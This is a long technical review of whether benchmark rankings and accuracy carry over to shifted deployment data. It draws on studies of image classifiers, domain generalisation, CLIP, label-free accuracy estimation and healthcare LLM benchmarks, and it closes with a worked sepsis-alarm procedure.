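A benchmark can rank systems correctly even if they are less accurate in deployment. Suppose system A scores 90% on a benchmark and system B scores 85%. If they score 70% and 65% in deployment, both have lost accuracy, but A is still better. If they instead score 70% and 75%, a developer who relied on the benchmark picked the wrong system. Researchers have often found that the rankings of image classifiers change much less than their scores when the data changes.

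### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same test pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. If the tuning had only fitted the classifiers to those pictures, the progress would disappear on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection it was drawn from, and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals.

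Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which was about five years' worth of progress. But the order of the classifiers hardly changed. These are some of the 66 that they tested on ImageNet:

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
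| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the relation between original and new accuracy well. On ImageNet, new accuracy was about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69. Each point gained on the old test therefore came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the later classifiers to the old pictures, their gains would have been smaller on the new ones.

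Luck in choosing the winner can't explain the 10.7-point fall either. The best ImageNet score had a standard error of about 0.18 points, so picking the luckiest of 1,000 equally good classifiers would have inflated the score by only about 0.6 points.

Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to small differences in how people selected the pictures. For ImageNet, paid workers had picked out the candidate pictures that showed a given class. The researchers built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates, varying only how often workers had to have picked a picture for it to be included. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match the original, 3.2 points lower on a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher on the pictures that workers picked most often. On each set, the classifiers' scores plotted against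 their original scores fitted a line.

The score therefore depended heavily on a detail of data cleaning that few ImageNet users would know about. But that detail doesn't fully explain the 11.8-point fall. Workers picked the pictures in the matched set 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the original pictures, so by this measure the matched set should have been no harder.

### Reusing a test set

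The rebuilt test sets don't rule out the possibility that reusing the original test sets inflated every classifier's score by a similar amount. All the new scores would then be lower than the old ones, but the order would stay the same. Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner check because the organisers usually split the test cases at random into public and private parts. Contestants see their public score after each submission, but the private scores stay hidden until the end. Since both parts normally come from the same distribution, a consistent difference between the two scores must come from reuse of the public part.

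*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. One competition received 35,247 submissions but had only 696 public test cases. The researchers found little or no overfitting in most competitions. Even among the best entries, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or did not split the data randomly, such as one competition that used brain recordings from seven people.

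This is strong evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm to scores, but it isn't evidence about rankings. Roelofs and colleagues left out changes in rank because noise alone can reorder nearly tied entries. For the same reason, a lead of a few tenths of a point on a leaderboard means little, even without overfitting.

### The accuracy line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how far the straight-line pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours to recent neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on data like its training data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis.

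They stretched both axes with the probit transform. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy is the $z$ that gives that share, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Percentages bunch up near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, and the transform spreads them out. The line on the stretched plot is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on benchmark}) + v$$

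The offset $v$ is the line's height for a model that scores 50% on the benchmark. If $v$ is negative, that model scores below 50% on the shifted data. The slope $u$ shows how much of a benchmark gain carries over. With $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, a model on the line scores the same on both datasets. The next table shows two other lines.

| Benchmark accuracy | Shifted accuracy, $u=1$, $v=-0.5$ | Shifted accuracy, $u=0.7$, $v=0$ |
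|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

With a slope of 1, all models drop by the same amount on the stretched scale, but stronger models lose fewer percentage points. A smaller slope narrows the gaps between models. If the slope is positive and the points lie on the line, the models rank in the same order on both datasets.

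How closely the points follow a line is measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst world region | 162 | 0.984 |
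| Animal photographs, with pretraining on ImageNet | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs, no pretraining | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite images come from the WILDS task on which models did significantly worse on later pictures, so accuracy can fall sharply while the models' ranking stays stable. The last row gives much weaker support for a linear trend than the others, although Miller and colleagues count its photographs among the successes.

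Changing a model's hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved it along the CIFAR-10 line but not off it. Miller and colleagues trained each model once and then tested it on new data. The language models that changed rank when researchers borrowed settings from another text collection were retrained on the new collection, so the two results don't conflict.

Models with similar scores can change order even when $R^2$ is high. With an $R^2$ of 0.996, the typical distance from the line is about 6% of the overall spread. If the models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, that distance is about 0.6 points, enough to reorder models within a point of each other. On OWE-Bench, the agents' rankings on provided and hidden cases had a rank correlation of 0.96, but one model would still have moved three places.

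### Why the points fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

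Now compare an old test set (mean $\mu_1$, standard deviation $\sigma_1$) with a new one ($\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$). Eliminating $s$ gives a line on the probit scale with

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

If the new pictures are harder on average, the line moves down. If their difficulty varies more, the line flattens. The classifiers' ranking can't change, because each classifier is described by one number and the same pictures are hard for all of them. The researchers don't claim this is the true explanation, but it points to an assumption that other kinds of data may violate.

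Miller and colleagues derive a line in another way, for linear classifiers on artificial data with two bell-shaped classes. If the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and moves the classes in a random direction, the slope is about $\alpha/\gamma$. With many input variables, a random direction is unlikely to line up with any one classifier's weaknesses, so it barely disturbs the line. An adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a direction that lined up with their weaknesses.

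Their analysis also implies that the linear relationship can fail if the shift changes how the input variables vary together. They tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was independent across pixels and 0.93 when it had the same correlations as real pictures.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, in his article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses findings like these to explain why benchmarks succeeded even though machine-learning researchers ignored statisticians' advice to lock test sets away. Researchers put their test sets online and competed on them for years, yet ImageNet still supported real improvements for nearly a decade. Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. But he argues that rankings do carry over, which makes them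 "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

His most striking example is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset of noisy web material that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because each network was trained from scratch, the result concerns the designs rather than particular trained models. It suggests that researchers developing designs on very different pictures could have reached the same conclusions about which were better.

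Hardt's argument justifies using a benchmark to choose between systems. It doesn't help a hospital decide whether the best available sepsis model is good enough to use, since that depends on how many false alarms the nurses would face.

Hardt also limits the argument to an earlier period. Developers train language models on different collections of text, so a weaker model may score higher because its training included more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. A ranking that combines many tasks can also change when weak models are added. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weak models that trail both A and B on the first two tasks but rank between them on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes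 the lead although neither model has changed.

Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. He concludes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet period don't extend to such benchmarks for language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview about his new book, introduces him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

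### Where the order breaks down

Even among image classifiers, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data has clear exceptions. One is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread. Miller and colleagues trained models on images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and this evidently affected models with equal scores to very different degrees.

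The ranking can also depend on how severe a shift is. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, such as snow, at five levels of severity. They found that the ranking of more than 40 classifiers could change with both the kind and the level, so a test at a single level would miss the effect of severity.

In some cases, models with higher benchmark accuracy do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause this. A model can fit the wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features. This may do little harm until those features change. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney and colleagues) also reports such cases.

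The evidence on practical tasks is mixed too. Earlier work cited by Recht and colleagues found that better ImageNet models usually did better on other image datasets after retraining. But *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang et al., 2023) found that gains on ImageNet often did not carry over to practical image tasks. Among intrusion detectors, the method that ranked first on data from one car ranked last on data from most of the others.

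### Recent tests on tables and text

*Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on data about loan repayment, children's blood lead levels and voting. In the voting data, for example, the models learned from the rest of the United States and predicted turnout in the South. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, as earlier studies found for older tabular methods.

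The evidence is fairly thin, because the researchers report no correlation coefficient and two of the nine models have no results for voting. The loan data contain an apparent exception, where two models with middling scores on familiar data did best after the shift, but the original ranking was too uncertain to show whether the shift had changed it. The familiar test set had only 278 cases, so each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.03 even if the two outcomes were equally common, and the models' scores ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74.

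A strong correlation can also be spurious. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) converted rows of census data into text and used language models to turn the text into lists of numbers. Some classifiers trained on these numbers gave the same answer for every person, so their accuracy was the share of people for whom that answer was right.

Suppose 50 classifiers fail like this and all score 60% on familiar data and 55% on shifted data. Another 50 work properly and average 80% and 75%. Among these 50, each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two scores are uncorrelated. A line fitted to all 100 would have an $R^2$ of about 0.96. It would separate working classifiers from broken ones but would not help in choosing among those that work.

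Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied text classifiers under provenance shift, in which the relation between a record's source and its label changes. Their tasks included finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from different sources. In training, about 20% of the records from one source were positive and 80% of those from the other. The shifted test reversed these shares but kept the overall share of positive cases and the mix of sources the same.

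The researchers trained a standard classifier with five random seeds on each of three datasets and measured its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group of cases it handles worst. Worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, with an $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97.

This experiment confirms that a developer can't use scores on familiar data to pick the safest of several training runs under this kind of shift. It doesn't show that rankings of different systems would change, because the five copies differed only by chance, and any relation is hard to detect among models with similar scores. Worst-group accuracy is also sometimes predictable, since the satellite results followed a line even though Miller and colleagues scored the later images by the worst region.

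### Shared errors and separate patterns

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, give a condition that explains much of this mixed evidence. One system leads another by the share of cases that only the leader gets right, minus the share that only its rival gets right:

$$\text{lead} = P(\text{only the leader is right}) - P(\text{only the rival is right})$$

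Cases that both systems get wrong don't appear in the formula, so they can become far more common, lowering both scores, without changing the lead. The ranking is therefore safe if, on both the old and the new data, the rival gets almost nothing right that the leader gets wrong.

ImageNet classifiers come close to meeting this condition. Mania and Sra compared 66 of them in pairs, and in 76% of the pairs, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 5% of the images. They also found that each pattern of disagreement, meaning which models were right and which were wrong, became at most 38% more common or 31% less common on the rebuilt test set, apart from a small allowance for rare combinations.

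The next table applies the worst such change to two pairs of systems in which one leads the other by 10 points. The last column uses the earlier example of a model that follows a shortcut and one that follows the intended feature, in a deployment where the shortcut stops working.

| | Similar errors | Independent errors | Shortcut against intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: only the leader is right | 15% | 28% | 14.25% |
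| Benchmark: only the rival is right | 5% | 18% | 4.25% |
| **Lead on the benchmark** | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| New data: only the leader is right | 10.4% | 19.3% | 7.5% |
| New data: only the rival is right | 6.9% | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| **Lead on the new data** | 3.5 points | −5.5 points | −35 points |

A benchmark ranking holds when a shift makes the same cases harder for every system. It can change when systems rely on different patterns and the shift affects one pattern more than another. The shortcut example shows why a developer can't tell from benchmark data alone whether a ranking will hold. On the benchmark, the two models' errors overlap about as much as those of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but the ranking reverses because the shift makes the cases that only the rival gets right ten times as common.

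Zech and colleagues trained five networks to detect pneumonia. The networks' ranking in Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking at the training hospitals, though some positions in the Indiana ranking are uncertain. The networks that could gain most from recognising the hospital also lost the most performance when that stopped helping.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that datasets showing the linear pattern are unfit for testing robustness to shortcuts. If a shift had broken a useful shortcut, the models that relied on it should have fallen below the others, and the line should have disappeared. By the same reasoning, many of the datasets used to argue that rankings are stable may contain only shifts that leave shortcuts working. A developer who expects new photographs similar to the old ones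 can reasonably trust the benchmark's ranking, but one moving a model to a hospital with different scanners has much less reason to, even if the ranking held on every dataset researchers had tried.

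## What narrows the gap and how to test for it

A developer who expects the data to change usually has to prepare before any labelled cases from the new setting exist. One option is to change how the model learns from existing data.

### Training algorithms for unseen domains

In domain generalisation, a developer trains on data from several domains, such as hospitals or camera sites, and hopes that the model will work in a domain it has never seen. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training data. Group-robust training minimises the loss in whichever training domain is worst. If $R_d(f)$ is the risk in domain $d$ and $w_d$ is that domain's share of the data, the two objectives are

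$$\min_f \sum_d w_d R_d(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_f \max_d R_d(f)$$

The group-robust algorithm gives more weight to domains with larger errors as training goes on. Suppose 80% of the training scans come from hospital A and 20% from hospital B, and a model can base its predictions on either the scanner type or a cloudy patch on the lung.

| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Average | Worst hospital |
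|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the scanner | 95% | 60% | 88% | 60% |
| Follow the cloudy patch | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the scanner, while group-robust training produces one that relies on the patch. But if the scanner were 95% accurate in both hospitals, group-robust training would also produce a model that relies on the scanner, because it can only reject a shortcut that already fails somewhere in the training data.

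Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the same differences between domains to look for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible in every training domain. The scanner fails this test because the best classifier for hospital A would give it much more weight than the best classifier for hospital B.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight algorithms of this general kind, including these two. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random configurations of every algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 configurations, one of which uses labelled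 data from the hidden domain that a developer would not have.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Group-robust | IRM | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Cases from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

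No algorithm beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit a larger network, randomly altered copies of the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. The rival algorithms might have improved on their own published results with the same changes, so this is another case where unequal effort exaggerated the gains from new methods.

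The averages hide a large difference on Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit helps to predict its label, but the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when the researchers chose settings using the hidden domain, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they used the training domains. Some IRM configurations had evidently learned to rely less on colour, but this gave them no advantage on validation data in which colour was useful, so they were not picked. This is why DomainBed treats the rule for choosing settings as part of the algorithm.

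Some of these algorithms can also lower performance. On DomainNet, which covers six visual styles, group-robust training scored 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary training. This is possibly because group-robust training gives more weight to domains with high error, even when they are simply hard, which leaves less weight for the others.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested which part of a network fails on hidden domains. They kept the network's features fixed and measured how well a new final classifier could do if it had the hidden domains' labels. If even the best such classifier does badly, the features are at fault; otherwise, the original classifier was misusing features that were good enough. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms had made the features similar across the training domains but not in the hidden one.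 On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, making the domains look alike left features that were worse for finding cancer. This fits the DANN result on satellite images, where more similar features did not reduce the total loss of accuracy.

DomainBed's own procedure is open to dispute because, for all datasets except the two of digits, it starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this leaks information about the test, because many of the hidden domains contain photographs much like ImageNet's. On a dataset of household and office objects, retraining only the final layer gave 67.9%, while retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. The score therefore came mostly from ImageNet and hardly at all from the training domains. When they started from a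 network trained on ImageNet's pictures without the labels, retraining only the final layer gave 43.4%, while retraining the whole network gave 57.3%. They also re-ran ten algorithms under revised rules, and the rankings changed.

The main conclusion has held up better than the rankings. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from several of the same researchers, still states that no algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports similar patterns on WILDS and in federated learning, where separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls DomainBed's result pivotal for the field.

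*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) names two newer methods with higher DomainBed scores, SWAD and MIRO, but still considers true generalisation an open challenge. SWAD looks for flat minima, which are solutions whose loss changes little when the network's parameters change slightly. A higher DomainBed score may also mean less than it used to. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds the benchmark's datasets too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because similar images were in the pretraining data.

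### Broader training data

The largest gains in robustness on ImageNet's variants came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the CLIP models lose about 6 points, half as many as most ImageNet classifiers do.

A more accurate model tends to do better on shifted data anyway, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used a measure that allows for this. Effective robustness is a model's height above the accuracy line described in the previous section:

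$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{benchmark}}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. If the line predicts 60% accuracy on the shifted data and a model scores 68%, the model's effective robustness is 8 points.

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the training objective. To test the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels. The captions did not make the model more robust. In a second experiment, they used simple word matching to turn the captions of a more varied collection into class labels, then trained a model on those labels without any language model. It did about as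 well as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures. The amount of data could not explain the robustness by itself, because adding data moves a model along the accuracy line but not off it. That left the variety of the images as the main cause.

But variety could help either because a model learns more general features from it or because the web collection might simply contain pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation on black-and-white sketches. They removed 8.3 million training images that were closer to the test sketches than any ImageNet image was. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explained little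 of CLIP's advantage.

But removing a sketch of a dog that resembled a test picture left many other sketches in the data. Some of the same researchers therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other artwork (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They found artwork still made up at least 6.4% of the filtered collection. They trained CLIP models on equal numbers of images with and without artwork, and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

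| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without artwork in training, accuracy on artwork fell by more than half. The model trained only on photographs was still as robust as the others on unusual photographs, such as objects seen from odd angles. Varied training photographs therefore helped with new photographs, but most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from having seen those styles in training.

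This makes broad data a good remedy for conditions a developer can foresee. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, someone who needs to classify cartoons can collect some cartoons, and the 2024 experiments suggest that a model trained on many photographs needs relatively few examples of artwork. Broad data helps less with conditions nobody thought to include, and adding sources carelessly can create a shortcut, as it did for the pneumonia networks when nearly all the cases came from one of two hospitals.

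### Adapting after deployment

Another option is to keep adapting the system after deployment. If labelled local data is available, the system can be retrained on it, which helped some of the intrusion detectors. Test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled inputs the system receives in use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought this approach promising but did not test it.

One version changes how a network scales its internal values. Many networks subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation in each layer, both computed from the training data. The adapted network computes them from recent inputs instead. This can correct for a camera that produces darker images, but it can also erase a real difference, as in the kidney clinic where rescaling made sick patients look typical.

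Another version adjusts the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. It does so by lowering the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. If most predictions are right, this can move the boundaries between classes into regions with few inputs. But entropy reaches its minimum of zero whenever the network is certain, whether or not it is right. A network that labels every event on a computer network "harmless" with complete certainty has zero entropy, and if one event in a thousand is an attack it is also 99.9% accurate.

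The developer therefore has to stop the adaptation before it goes that far, by choosing a learning rate, a number of steps, a batch size and a rule for restoring the original network. There are no labels for tuning these hyperparameters. Entropy can't replace a validation score, because the useless network above has the best possible entropy. Settings that worked for an earlier shift may not suit the next one. Running a frozen copy alongside the adapted system, and labelling a small sample of the cases where the two disagree, would at least show whether the adaptation was helping.

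### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a system can't be made to work everywhere, its owner would like to know where it fails. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. A simple one, average thresholded confidence (ATC), works in three steps:

1. Score the model on labelled validation cases. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 right.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 900 of those 1,000 cases exceed, say 0.72.
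3. Count how many deployment inputs exceed the same threshold. If 780 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

The method assumes that the number of confident answers still equals the number of correct answers when the data change, though the 780 confident answers need not be the correct ones. A shortcut can break this assumption. A model that relies on the type of scanner may be just as confident in a new hospital, so the estimate stays at 95% while the true accuracy is 50%.

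Some failures cannot be detected by any method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled inputs. If two states have identical households but different food stamp rules, any such method will give the same estimate for both states, even though a model trained on one state's rules will be less accurate in the other.

Yu and colleagues tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracy, and counted the method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows ATC and a method based on how often different models agree.

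| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Animal photographs from new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
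| Chest X-rays from the hardest group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier papers had relied heavily on artificial corruption. Nine of the ten methods were effective on corrupted CIFAR pictures, but only four were effective on corrupted ImageNet pictures and two on a smaller version of that set. ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets, but it failed on the hospital data, where developers most need a warning. In the face dataset, most blond people in the training pictures are women, so models use gender as a shortcut for hair color and confidently label blond men as not blond.

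A high rank correlation also means only that a method puts models in roughly the right order. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) measured the error of the estimates themselves. ATC's estimate was off by an average of 1.3 points on one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 4.6 on another, and almost 6 on Amazon reviews with a different mix of cases. One cause is that ATC uses the same confidence threshold for every class, though a given level of confidence can be more reliable for one class than for another. Their method allows for this and cut the error on the reviews to between 1.0 and 1.4 points, but it did worse than ATC on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures.

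A sudden fall in this kind of estimate is therefore a good reason to label some cases, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Listing the assumptions behind a test

A test can also go wrong because its designers never wrote down how it differs from real use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) divides the assumptions that connect a test to real use into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions are about the conversation, such as who writes the questions and whether there is a second message. Researchers can test them by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, such as whether patients follow the advice, and testing them requires data on people's decisions or health.

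They applied this to Bean and colleagues' trial, in which chatbots named a relevant condition far more often on their own than when people used them.

| Conditions | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's full description in one message | 95% | |
| Patient's own description in one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversation with the patient | 64% | 19 points |
| Patient gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

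A benchmark with patients' own words and several messages could therefore have revealed about half of the loss. The rest appeared only when people had to make the decision. The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, as with the earlier division between a new mix of people and a changed relation. The last 30 points are what remained after the first two steps, so they include anything those steps missed. Raman and colleagues present the figures as an illustration from one study.

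They propose testing in stages. A benchmark's creators would publish a card listing its assumptions, and a hospital would mark the ones that don't hold there. The hospital would then collect a modest number of real conversations, measure how much each broken task assumption lowers performance, and improve the system. After that, it would pay for a behavioural study or randomised trial of the most important untested outcome assumptions. The cheap tests come first so that a system that can't understand patients' questions never reaches a trial. Nobody has yet shown that such cards change what hospitals do.

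Skipping the last stage can hide a failure. In one trial that Raman and colleagues describe, a language model advised health workers who were testing patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers liked the notes written with its help and reconsidered some of their decisions, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. If the evaluation had measured only the workers' opinions, the model would have appeared successful.

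### Whether the evidence settles the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ask a stricter question, which is whether a benchmark result determines what to do. Let $E(s)$ be the evidence that a benchmark records about a candidate $s$, and $D(s)$ the right action for that candidate. The benchmark is complete for the decision if there is some rule $\phi$ such that

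$$D(s) = \phi(E(s)) \quad \text{for every } s$$

This fails when two candidates have the same evidence but need different actions. Any statistic calculated from that evidence will be the same for both, so telling them apart requires measuring something else.

One example uses Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds. Seven tests served as the benchmark and the result of another test as the decision, and 97.9% of the evidence was ambiguous. That figure overstates the problem, because one exception makes a whole group of matching compounds ambiguous. Predicting the majority result in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of new compounds.

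A cautious rule allows a decision only when at least 50 earlier compounds with the same seven results all had the same outcome, and otherwise requires the extra test. With this rule, wrong decisions fell to 0.027%. In a second example, the benchmark task was to predict the energy needed to form a material, but the decision depended on its band gap, an electronic property. Wrong decisions there fell from 20.3% to 0.128%.

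Almost all of this improvement came from making the missing measurement. The rule settled only 0.66% of the compounds and 2.46% of the materials on the existing evidence and sent the rest for testing. The extra measurement is worthwhile for the materials if it costs less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision, and for the compounds if it costs less than about 1.2% as much. If the extra test costs $100, a wrong decision about a compound would need to cost roughly $8,500 or more to justify it.

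Mansouri and Arai also suggest using the framework to choose which measurement to add. In one test, their method picked a measurement that settled 72.0% of new cases with few errors, while the usual methods picked one that settled 15.1%. The test was easy, however, because the better measurement was another calculation of the band gap that had a 0.98 correlation with the answer, and the alternative was a copy of the benchmark's own measurement with noise added.

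The framework is still useful for finding what a score doesn't measure. A sepsis model could have the same AUC at two hospitals with different rates of sepsis, and only one hospital might be able to cope with the false alarms.

### A procedure for a sepsis alarm

Suppose five hospitals have developed a sepsis alarm and want to introduce it at a sixth. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow from the evidence so far.

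1. Write down the decision. The sixth hospital will use the alarm if it catches at least 60% of sepsis cases with at most four false alarms for each correct one, a precision of 20%. Listing the assumptions at this stage shows which of the later steps matter most.

2. Choose a split that matches this use. The alarm will meet new patients at a later date, so the developers train on older admissions, test on the newest, and keep each patient's records on one side of the split. They remove inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion, such as orders for antibiotics.

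3. Hold out whole hospitals. The developers train on four hospitals and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each has been the test. They look at the worst result as well as the average. If one hospital does much worse, they check its units, missing values and definition of sepsis before changing the model.

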